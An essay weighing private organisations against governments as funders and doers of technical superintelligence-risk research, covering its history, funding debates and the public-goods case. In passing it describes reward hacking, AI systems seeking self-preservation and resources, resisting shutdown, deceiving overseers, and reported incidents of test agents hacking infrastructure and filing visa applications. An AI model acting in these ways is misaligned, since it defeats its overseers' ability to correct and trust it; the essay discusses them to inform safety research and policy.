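# Who Should Do Technical Work on Superintelligence Risk: Private Research Organisations or Governments

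## What the question is and who does the work now

Technical work on superintelligence risk is the research and testing meant to keep extremely capable AI systems from causing human extinction. Small private and academic groups began it in the 2000s, when most AI scientists ignored the danger. Companies that build AI now do some of it too, and a few governments have joined them since 2023. People who agree that the work matters disagree about who should pay for it, do it and check the results, and above all about how large a role governments should have.

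### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. No developer has shown that it has one. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The two terms have the same legal meaning for now, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Under that usage, a spam filter could qualify. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, objected that the word already refers to vastly superhuman AI, which people could control only with great difficulty, if at all, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. The debate about extinction concerns superintelligence in Krueger's sense.

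An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. The usual account of how AI could lead to either outcome starts with a system that becomes better at designing AI than the people who built it. Its developers could have it design a successor, which could then design a better one. After a few rounds of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, nobody may understand the newest system well enough to correct it. If that system also controls things people depend on, and its goals differ from theirs, they may have no way to stop it. White House officials sketched this scenario in 2016 and described its outcome as humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", in a passage reprinted in MIRI's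 *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. People disagree about how likely any of this is.

Technical safety work means research on making advanced AI behave as intended, and tests of whether a given system does. It does not include law, diplomacy or campaigning.

Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue what its designers want. One of their standing problems is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. It arises because developers train many systems by having a program score their actions and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Suppose developers give a cleaning robot one point for each mess it clears, in a house with ten messes. A robot that clears them all and stops earns ten points. A robot that then tips over the bin five times and sweeps up each time earns fifteen, so training favours the second robot.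 The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, described this problem to the White House in 2016 and named it among four topics on which researchers could start at once. Researchers look for scoring rules and training methods that don't reward this kind of cheating. Somebody can watch a cleaning robot, but the worry about superintelligence is that a more capable system would find more loopholes while its overseers noticed fewer of them.

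Model testing measures what an existing system does. Scale AI, a private company, built one such test, DualChem, in partnership with the US government's AI testing centre. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and Scale withheld them from the public so that no model could have learned the answers in training. The company ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find this pattern.

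From the company's own results, an official can learn some of what current models know and will disclose in chemistry. The results don't fix any model or show whether a system would resist correction by its operators, which is closer to the extinction question. It is even harder to test AI agents, which carry out many steps without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way. No standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

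### The organisations

Four kinds of organisation do most of this work, and each has a characteristic handicap.

- Private non-profits such as MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), METR and Redwood Research can take up a problem before any voter or customer cares about it, but they need donors, and they can examine the newest models only as far as the developers allow.
- University groups can train researchers and spend years on a theoretical question, but they can't afford to build frontier models of their own.
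- Safety teams inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), can study a model during training and change it, but their employer decides what they publish and when the product ships.
- Public institutes can work with security agencies and put their findings directly before ministers, but the two best known, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rely on the companies' cooperation, and their political masters can change their leaders and their mandate.

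The American centre shows how quickly the last of these can happen. The Associated Press reported that the centre's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and that his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The four kinds overlap. DualChem came from a commercial contractor working with a public institute, and the AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models it has reason to examine. So one body can pay for a piece of work, another can do it and a third can check it.

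### Six degrees of public involvement

State involvement in this work can be divided into six levels, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

1. Monitoring. Officials keep track of progress and risk without intervening. In 2016 the White House suggested repeated surveys of experts and forecasting tournaments, and asked researchers which milestones would show that human-level AI was close (one proposal was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of housecleaning). A recent British example is the letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November to brief him on the growing risks.
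2. Funding research. The state pays and somebody else does the work. AISI, for instance, offers grants to outside researchers.
3. Doing research. Here the state employs the scientists. AISI's staff have published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. They have also measured how far open-weight models, which anybody can download, trail closed ones in hacking skill. The lag for recent models was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
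4. Testing models. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported. The administration did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
5. Making binding rules. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that don't comply.
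6. Running or halting development. No government has openly done either with superintelligence. The nearest thing to a public example is the Genesis Mission, under which the US Department of Energy is to build an AI platform for science out of national laboratories' supercomputers and data, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Its purpose is faster scientific discovery, so it illustrates a state building AI systems and little more than that.

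Some measures fall between two degrees. On 9 October 2026 the White House said that AI companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that officials named no penalty for companies that fail to report. Without a penalty, the measure is worded as a rule but amounts to monitoring.

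Although the degrees are numbered, people can accept one without accepting those below it or being close to accepting the next. In 2016 Stephen Smith of AAAI, a professional society of AI researchers, urged the White House to fund AI safety engineering and in the same submission opposed any curb on AI research motivated by fear of superintelligence. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, but somebody could share that aim and still doubt that a government laboratory would do good alignment research. The Trump administration has arranged tests of models and taken up a little state development by launching a state AI platform, yet it dismissed calls to regulate the industry, skipping the binding rules that come between testing and state development.

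In car safety, one agency combines several degrees of government involvement. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards. A government need not combine these roles for AI. It could require tests by law and leave private firms to run them, or pay for university research and regulate nothing.

Whether private organisations or governments should do this work is therefore several questions, which depend on different facts. The case for public grants depends largely on whether donors and companies already pay for enough research. Whether the state should do research itself depends more on whether it can hire and keep good researchers. The case for binding rules depends largely on how companies behave without them. Supporting state-run development requires a reason to think that a government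 racing to build a superintelligence would take more care than a company.

### From 2000 to late 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky then grew worried that future systems could become superintelligent and dangerous, and by 2005 the institute had moved to Silicon Valley and shifted its focus to these risks. It took the name MIRI in 2013. Research centres at universities followed. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012.

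Large private grants began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that used the money to support 37 research teams. A year later the White House held four workshops on AI, one of them on safety and control, and invited public comment. Respondents disagreed about whether the danger was real and whether public money should be spent on addressing it. The resulting report recommended investment in long-term research but advised against letting fears of superintelligence drive policy.

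Britain and the United States announced the first public AI safety institutes in 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 and now puts policy and public communication first, though it continues some technical research.

By November 2026 the American institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, while Britain's AISI had warned in its letter to Burnham that AI companies already use their own systems to build the next generation, and that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. AISI also found no reliable evidence that existing methods would be enough to control substantially more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying a Politico report.

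Burnham responded on 30 November by announcing a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised that during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 he would seek an international agreement whose principles would include independent checks on developers (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*, 2026). For now, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, but they were free to decline.

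## The case for leaving the work to private and academic groups

The White House asked for comments on AI in June 2016 and received 161 responses, according to its *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Smart Regulations* (2016) that most respondents thought existing regulation was enough, with changes only where necessary. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, was among those who argued against regulating before any harm had appeared. Two other respondents held opposite views of the danger but gave the government similar advice.

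### Two submissions from 2016

Ryan Hagemann was a policy analyst at the Niskanen Center, a libertarian advocacy group. In *Public Interest Comment*, Hagemann (2016) wrote that AI at the time did only narrow work, such as web search and voice assistance, and he thought it unclear whether a runaway malevolent AI was possible at all. He borrowed the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks, which people can quantify, and uncertainties, which they can't. Because nobody could quantify an AI apocalypse, he argued, officials shouldn't discuss it as though it were a known risk. He thought doing so would invite rules that nobody had checked against the technology's benefits, among which he listed better screening for autism, disease prevention through genetics, and new aids for people who can't see or hear.

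He thought private researchers were already giving the risks of superintelligence enough attention. He called them "ahead of the curve", and his main example was OpenAI, then a non-profit that described itself as free of any need to earn a return. He concluded that regulators should "stand down for the time being", leaving the government a few jobs such as monitoring developments and bringing companies and academics together. He quoted with approval a line from the Future of Life Institute in favour of supporting AI safety research, so he did not object to the research itself. He thought the government should step in once a cost-benefit analysis showed a clear need.

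His example is now a poor one because OpenAI has become a commercial developer, and in 2026 its agents hacked the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Even *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026), which opposes a ban, treats that incident as a real security problem.

MIRI's submission to the White House, written by its then executive director, Nate Soares, was mostly a list of research problems. Soares wrote that AI would eventually surpass people in general reasoning, and that the danger lay in machines that pursue their programmed goals too well. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how this happens. If an outcome depends on *n* variables and the designers' objective includes only *k* of them, a system that optimises the objective has no reason to keep the other *n* − *k* within bounds, and will often push them to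 extremes. For a car told only to minimise journey time, *k* is 1, and the variables left out include the passengers' comfort and the safety of pedestrians. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both would help it finish whatever task it had.

Soares wanted work on how to specify goals, on how to make systems pursue them reliably, and on how to make systems tolerate their designers' mistakes. One problem of the last sort is to write an objective that lets people shut a system down and gives the system no incentive either to cause the shutdown or to prevent it. He also recommended a research agenda led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain. (Amodei now runs Anthropic, and he comes up again below as somebody who wants the state to set the pace of AI progress.)

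Soares argued that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety, whether they worked for a company or a state, so governments should give them reasons to cooperate. He recommended "against broad regulatory interventions" because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and the technology could do a great deal of good in the near term. He asked for more technical research instead, but didn't say who should pay for it. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI told the White House, in a comment that MIRI reprinted, that public funding could help researchers start early.

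Hagemann opposed regulation because he thought the danger was probably imaginary. Soares thought the danger was real, but opposed regulation because he thought nobody yet knew enough to write good rules. Hagemann's argument no longer applies once serious harm looks realistic, while Soares's no longer applies once researchers know what a safe system requires, or once developers are racing anyway. MIRI now wants an international halt, which is arguably less of a reversal than it seems.

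The White House concluded in 2016 that the right near-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. This conclusion was easier to believe when officials thought human-level AI was at least decades away.

### Expertise

Private groups took superintelligence seriously before governments did. MIRI was working on the danger more than a decade before the White House asked about it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early overview for private donors, described powerful agents with misaligned values as plausible this century and warned that rapid progress could leave society underprepared.

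John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, expects officials to keep doing badly. In a discussion under *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, Wentworth (2023) wrote that the politicians who control public research budgets nearly always understand nothing about alignment. They can share out the money for political reasons or defer to whoever the field regards as its experts. In 2016, deferring would have meant listening to AAAI, the professional society that told the White House most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. Wentworth argued that private funders at least understood enough to notice a problem that most people were ignoring.

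Some sceptics apply the same reasoning to law. They argue that a legislature can require a thorough review of every powerful model, but if nobody knows how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the review will reassure people without protecting them. Their opponents answer that recognising an unsafe system should be easier than building a safe one, and that a cautious rule could forbid any system that nobody can show to be safe.

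The history supports the expertise argument less than it seems to, because most AI specialists also dismissed the danger. Those who worried were a small minority, and outside funders, public or private, had no easy way to identify them. Not all of them wanted to keep the state out. Bill Hibbard argued for democratic control over AI's development in his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, as he recalled in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*.

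Officials can also learn the subject or hire people who already know it. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, found that technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was "playing catch-up", and took this as a reason to build capacity inside the state. IFP, another think tank, wants Congress to give the American testing centre at least $84 million a year. Officials don't have to judge every proposal themselves, either. Many agencies ask outside scientists to choose among applications. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, starts many projects and ends most of them, which suits people who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed. But they still need a clear target to judge the projects by, and alignment researchers disagree about what the target is.

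Respondents to an informal survey of the field valued a 5% improvement in US AI policy about as highly as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 13 technical AI academics. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* found this wildly implausible, since the US government has a $6 trillion budget and can bind every leading lab. If the commenter is right, even clumsy government action could matter more than well-judged private grants, but its scale means it could also do more harm.

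### Plurality

A scientist with an unfashionable idea needs only one willing patron, and is more likely to find one when there are many potential patrons. The Medici family supported Galileo, and Darwin lived on his father's money. A single agency that sends every proposal to the same panel may reject the idea each time. Private backing also let MIRI reverse its original purpose without government approval.

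Private donors can also keep funding research when politicians lose interest. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, points to the summit series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. By early 2025 it had become the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. A research programme that depended on those governments could have lost its funding over that period.

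Private funding has come from very few sources. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, a member of FAR, a private safety research group, complained of "a serious lack of diversity in funding", and others gave figures that support this. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants worth over $70 million, averaging about $1.3 million each. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed individuals and small projects, made 135 grants worth about $5 million in total, and about 40% of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Another large donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed that November. Some groups never received the grants FTX had promised, and others were afraid to spend the FTX money they had received in case creditors demanded it back.

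An alignment researcher whose idea Open Philanthropy's staff disliked had few other places to seek funding. This gives researchers a reason to want more funders, and a public agency would be one. Wanting several funders is a reason to oppose public grants only if donors withdraw when the government starts funding the work, or if the agency becomes so large that all researchers shape their work to please it.

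### Distortion

Wentworth expects a large public budget to have that effect. The dispute began in July 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, when somebody asked why so few people were lobbying for public grants. Wentworth replied that he would "take a lack of funding" over public funding.

Another participant asked Wentworth to imagine $100 billion a year for alignment, and argued that even a very wasteful system would surely produce more than a few hobbyists, just as today's cancer researchers produce more than 300 perfectly coordinated ones would. Wentworth replied that cancer treatments do worse in clinical trials than treatments for other diseases. He thought it plausible that a tenfold cut in cancer funding would bring the success rate back to normal and leave the benefits about the same. However, he said he was estimating by eye from a chart, and the chart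 can't isolate the effect of public money because drug companies pay for many of the trials.

Wentworth's better argument was what he called the "median researcher" problem: a field's average researchers, rather than its best, decide which results become famous. When a government announces a huge alignment budget, people arrive with projects that are about alignment in name only, and Wentworth expected them to make up more than 90% of the field before long. They then sit on the grant panels and fund work like their own. Newcomers learn the wrong standards from them, and an official who consults an expert will usually get a poor one. He gave the precedent of psychology, where many celebrated findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, and he blamed this on the typical psychologist not knowing enough statistics to spot a bad study. Cancer research still makes progress because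 a trial eventually shows whether a drug works, but alignment researchers have no such test.

His critics named two fields that have done well on public money, machine learning and French mathematics. The commenter who raised machine learning believed it was largely publicly funded, which is truer of university departments than of the companies that train frontier models. The field is huge and keeps advancing, perhaps because experiments give quick answers and its top conferences reject about three papers in four. France has unusually many secure academic posts for its size, all funded by the state. By one critic's count, it had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, against 15 for the much larger United States.

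Medals are a delayed and imprecise measure of funding policy. Asia Times pointed out that the science policy behind a prize may have changed by the time it is awarded. Winners also move between countries. Hong Wang, who won in 2026, studied in France and took her doctorate at MIT. Still, it would be hard to conclude from French mathematics that public salaries ruin abstract research.

Wentworth's defenders replied that mathematics is a special case because a reader can follow a proof line by line and become certain that it is valid. An alignment paper can contain flawless mathematics that has nothing to do with how real AI systems behave, and a referee can't settle that by reading the paper. One participant offered an analogy he had learned from Wentworth. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop.

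Wentworth didn't think it would help much for the state to fund the parts of alignment where experiments do give quick answers, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. He allowed that such work can lay useful foundations, but he expected the deadly failures to be the ones that no experiment reveals in advance, so researchers who chase measurable results would ignore them.

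One of the critics noticed an awkward consequence of this reply. If nobody can check alignment research, then private funders can't check it either, and a foundation is guessing just as a ministry would be. Wentworth's argument needs private grantmakers to be better guessers, and he believes they are. A critic who had talked to several of them said that they mostly went by superficial markers and rarely looked hard at the technical details. Neither side offered any data. Large public grants also aren't necessary for other work to be passed off as safety work. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* describes this "safety washing" as already "all over the place".

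Wentworth was also less certain than his opening line suggests. He was confident that a large amount of undirected public money would do at most a tenth of the good that its size implied, but unsure whether it would do net harm. He leaned towards expecting harm because of a separate worry that public money would speed up research that makes AI more capable. That seems to me more an objection to loosely worded grants than to public grants in general.

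The conditions attached to funding also matter. Toivanen (2026), in *Public Funding of Universities*, argues that universities need base funding with almost no conditions, because science is long-term and unpredictable. If officials pay salaries and let researchers choose their topics, the officials don't have to judge alignment research, and the researchers have no reason to relabel their work as alignment. The drawback is that few of those researchers may choose to work on alignment.

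### Attention

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy and so has paid for a good deal of the private work, wrote in *How major governments can help with the most important century* that most of the ways governments might get involved made him nervous. He contrasts people who focus on caution, and worry that a careless race to advanced AI could end badly for everyone, with people who focus on competition, and worry that another country will build it first. He expects governments to lean towards competition, so an official who learns how powerful AI could become may respond by trying to build it faster. He also thinks governments are "stickier" than companies, meaning that they find it harder to drop a rule or a project that no longer makes sense.

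Later events partly support him. In 2026 President Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, wins!", as Thornhill reports in *Going faster will only slow AI down*. Once officials realised that unrestricted releases carried security risks, some wanted developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must with a new medicine. The government later shut down public access to Anthropic's Mythos model over a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed many openly available models shared. Lawfare reports both episodes and warns that licensing could stifle innovation.

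Others fear that official alarm will concentrate power in a few firms. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. In *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses*, McGarry (2026) directs this criticism at Amodei, who wants limits on the pace of AI progress but won't fully adopt them at Anthropic until they bind the whole industry. McGarry expects the result to be a cartel that protects Anthropic's market share. This may be a good reason to distrust a rule that a large company has asked for, but it has little bearing on a university grant, which doesn't protect any company's market share.

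The attention argument for keeping governments uninvolved has also lost much of its force. It made most sense when officials had barely noticed superintelligence, but they have noticed it now, and the companies were racing before they did. Thornhill worries that a disaster in the absence of safeguards would set off a furious backlash and regulatory overreaction, the outcome advocates of restraint most want to avoid. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar case for some preparation now, partly to prevent badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

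Karnofsky still saw a role for the state in research. He suggested that the National Science Foundation and DARPA, which together spend over $10 billion a year, fund alignment work on the most crucial problems.

### Restraint

Many people still support Hagemann's point about costs, and they usually add a list of failed predictions. The R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) compares fears about AI with the supposed Mayan prophecy for 2012. McGarry recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted in 2016 that radiologists would disappear, and notes that hospitals now employ more of them than ever.

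Lists of failed forecasts are a fair warning against trusting confident forecasters, but they are weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to cite a correct forecast of it. Forecasters also underestimate change. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* gives the example of the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year.

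Robert Atkinson, who ran the technology think tank ITIF, shared a panel with Soares and Russell in 2015. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* summarises the discussion. Atkinson agreed that safety work should start at once, but warned that talk of doomsday could cut off research funding. For safety research, at least, the alarm brought in money, including Musk's $10 million donation that same year.

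The hardest objection to Hagemann's view is that waiting may leave too little time to prepare. He wanted officials to observe without intervening until the harm became realistic. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that governments must start before very powerful AI exists because the institutions to govern it take years to build. A government also can't monitor AI properly without people who can test models. The objection applies even if disaster is unlikely, provided that government is slow and the technology might move quickly. Decision theorists have formal rules for choosing when people can't agree on the probability, and some of those rules favour acting early.

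One can also doubt the extinction story without wanting governments to hold back. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* questions estimates of the chance of extinction but still argues that governments should account for the risks of AI, because software doesn't have to be conscious or autonomous to do terrible damage.

### What current defenders reject

By November 2026, proposals for government intervention had become drastic. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's head of AI warned that superintelligence was arriving. Most current defenders of government restraint are arguing against measures like these, and they say much more about rules and bans than about research.

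Thierer, of the R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that European regulation and American state mandates threatened to squeeze the country's AI developers. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, wants to balance the risks "without shutting down innovation". Raus argues that a ban would leave America exposed to Chinese developers who ignored it, and that laws against fraud and hacking already cover most of the harm AI might cause. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner rejects licensing but welcomes the American centre's voluntary tests as an early warning system. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, write that government testing used to divide people who wanted fast development from people who wanted oversight.

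| Who | Rejects | Accepts or asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Hagemann, 2016 | Binding rules, until a cost-benefit analysis supports them | Monitoring |
| MIRI, 2016 | Broad regulation | More technical research; incentives for developers to cooperate |
| Wentworth, 2023 | Public research grants | Private grants |
| Karnofsky | Early commitment to particular rules or state projects | Monitoring; public research grants |
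| McGarry, 2026 | Binding rules, including a pace set by the state | No public role named |
| Raus, 2026 | A ban on superintelligence | Existing law, with narrow new rules to fill gaps |
| Washington Examiner, 2026 | Licensing and confrontational regulation | Voluntary testing by a public institute |

Only Wentworth objects to government funding for alignment research. He objects because he takes the danger seriously and fears that public money would spoil the work. Someone who agreed with McGarry about every proposed rule could still want the National Science Foundation to fund alignment research.

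## The case for public money and public research institutes

Economists have long argued for paying for research out of taxes, and their argument fits work on superintelligence fairly well. Once a method for catching an AI system that deceives its overseers is published, a hundred companies can use it as easily as one, and the people who discovered it can't charge any of them. Economists call a thing with both features a public good. Private buyers pay for too little of it, so governments usually have to supply it, as they do with armies.

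### Why private spending falls short

Suppose ten companies train frontier models, and a $60 million research project would produce such a method. The method would save each company $20 million by reducing failures, or $200 million in total, so the project is well worth doing. But a company that funded it alone would spend $60 million to save $20 million. If all ten split the bill, each would pay $6 million and gain $14 million overall. A company that refused to pay, and read the paper after the other nine had funded it, would gain the full $20 million. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding, and the project may never start. A government could tax each company $6 million and fund the work, and all ten would be better off.

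Real frontier development is more concentrated than this. A company that stood to gain $100 million of the $200 million would pay the whole $60 million itself, even though its competitors would benefit too. A handful of companies can also negotiate more easily than hundreds can. So an industry consortium might solve the free-rider problem without state help.

If the project cost $300 million, even a perfectly disciplined consortium would turn it down, because the companies would still gain only $200 million between them. But suppose the method also makes a catastrophe less likely, and that this is worth $1 billion to everybody else. The project would then bring $1.2 billion of benefits for $300 million, and no company would want to pay for it. The $1 billion is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no part in the decision.

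The danger from superintelligence is an externality, because a developer collects the revenue from a new model while about eight billion people bear the risk of extinction. The developer's executives would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but an executive who weighs only her own life against the company's profits will accept far more risk than one who weighs everyone's. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release alone loses customers to its rivals and makes the world hardly any safer. Lawsuits also do little to deter a company when the harm would exceed everything it owns.

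These two failures call for different remedies. If the only problem were that developers ignore the danger to others, a tax or a strict rule could make them take it into account. They would then pay for more safety work themselves, and the government wouldn't have to employ any scientists. The argument for public research money depends more on the free-rider problem, which would remain under the strictest rules because a well-regulated company still gains nothing by doing its competitors' research for them.

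A company can avoid free-riders by keeping its method secret. The method is then what economists call a club good, which many can use at once but its owner can withhold. The owner can earn money from it, but developers without it go on building less safe systems. Public funders can prevent this by paying only for work that researchers publish.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a paper from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, accept most of this reasoning but add some complications. Safety knowledge is a public good, but inputs such as computer chips and skilled researchers are not, because each can serve only one project at a time. So if there are few good alignment researchers, a large public budget may at first raise their salaries more than it raises the amount of research. The paper also warns that companies may invest less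 if everybody expects them to bear the cost of research and give away the findings. Calling safety a responsibility of all humanity could also understate the responsibility of the few developers and states that create most of the risk.

The theory also can't establish how large the shortfall is. Some donors care about strangers and future generations, and they have paid for much of the field without expecting a return. Economists would predict that such people give too little in total, but that total could still be large.

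### One funder, many funders or all states

Governments can free-ride too. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if it pays for a discovery that prevents extinction, most of the benefit goes to people in other countries, who didn't pay for it. Whether this is a problem depends on the kind of public good. The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into several kinds in his book *Why Cooperate?*, and AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, applied his categories to superintelligence.

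| Kind of good | What determines how much of it the world gets | Barrett's example | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most successful effort by one country or group | Defence against asteroids | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The least that any country does | Eradicating a disease | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | The efforts of all countries added together | Slowing climate change | Yes |

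AI Impacts classed the technical problems of alignment as a single best effort, meaning that one actor can solve them for everybody. Asteroid deflection is another example. A rich country will pay for it alone to save its own citizens, and everybody else survives too. If the classification is right, a single willing government could fund alignment research without a treaty, and everybody could use the resulting method.

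One success would be enough, but nobody knows which approach will succeed. If each approach has a 10% chance, trying five independent ones gives about a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. The gain disappears if all five rest on the same mistaken assumption, as they might if one panel chose them. So even for a single-best-effort good, several funders with different tastes are better than one, provided they don't copy one another.

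AI Impacts described a future in which governments drive the development of superintelligence, through state projects or tight control of companies. It expected countries in that future to make a substantial attempt at the technical problems as long as they weren't racing each other. But industry was in the lead in 2016, as AI Impacts acknowledged, and it still is, so a government that wants a solution has to study systems it doesn't own and then persuade or force the owners to use what it finds. The condition that countries not race each other is also poorly met. Alignment researchers also lack evidence as convincing as an asteroid's orbit, which astronomers can show to a finance minister, and the classification leaves out this difference.

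Model testing involves both designing tests and running them. Designing a good test is a single best effort, since one team can write a set of chemistry questions that everybody else uses. Running the test is closer to a weakest-link good, because each new model needs testing and any model left untested may be dangerous. Blomquist and colleagues treat the development of testing standards as an aggregate effort. They compare it with controlling the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which required the cooperation of both the countries that produced them and the countries that used them. They worry that developers would otherwise move to places with laxer rules. That is a good reason for many governments to require the tests, but one well-funded institute could still write them.

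Safe deployment is the clearest weakest-link good. If one developer releases a system that nobody can control, the care others took doesn't help. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, said in a statement to the US Senate that once researchers solve alignment, somebody must still ensure that all actors adopt the solution. For now, "all actors" means the few developers near the frontier. But if freely downloadable models trail the best by months, as AISI found for hacking skill, the number of places where something could go wrong will grow quickly. Blomquist and colleagues therefore want basic monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI. Poorer countries may need help to pay for it, and some may suspect that safety requirements are a way of keeping them behind.

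Barrett also described goods that depend on countries refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts put one of its main worries in this class: that the leaders of a country with superintelligence would keep the benefits for themselves or their allies. Research grants can do little to prevent this.

### The commercial reason to make AI reliable

Companies already pay for a good deal of safety research, so it is fair to ask why the state should pay as well. They have a commercial reason to do this work, since customers don't want products that ignore their instructions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the Google Brain agenda that Soares also recommended, lists problems such as reward hacking, where a cleaning robot might cover up messes instead of cleaning them. A company that sold such a robot would lose repeat customers. Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental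 projects, told the White House in 2016 that the problems on the agenda were the right ones for companies to work on to build better products.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks companies will neglect safety altogether, but it works best for failures that customers notice, survive and complain about. The failure that alignment researchers fear most is a system that behaves well, and so sells very well, until it is powerful enough that nobody can stop it. Machine learning researchers often learn fastest by building something and seeing what happens, but Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, told the White House that this would be the wrong way to approach superintelligence. He wanted them to copy computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

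Sometimes the safer product is less profitable. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, gives the example of an AI that can't act on its own. It would be safer, but a company that sold only this kind would give up many of the most lucrative uses. Customers won't pay enough extra to replace that revenue, because each of them gets the whole benefit of a more capable product and bears only a tiny share of the added risk.

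Commercial incentives also favour particular kinds of safety research. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer often makes it more powerful too. Their examples include improvements in reliability, much of alignment research, and methods for supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. Other work is easier to separate from capabilities, such as shutdown mechanisms, testing protocols, tools that detect harmful output, and procedures for responding to accidents.

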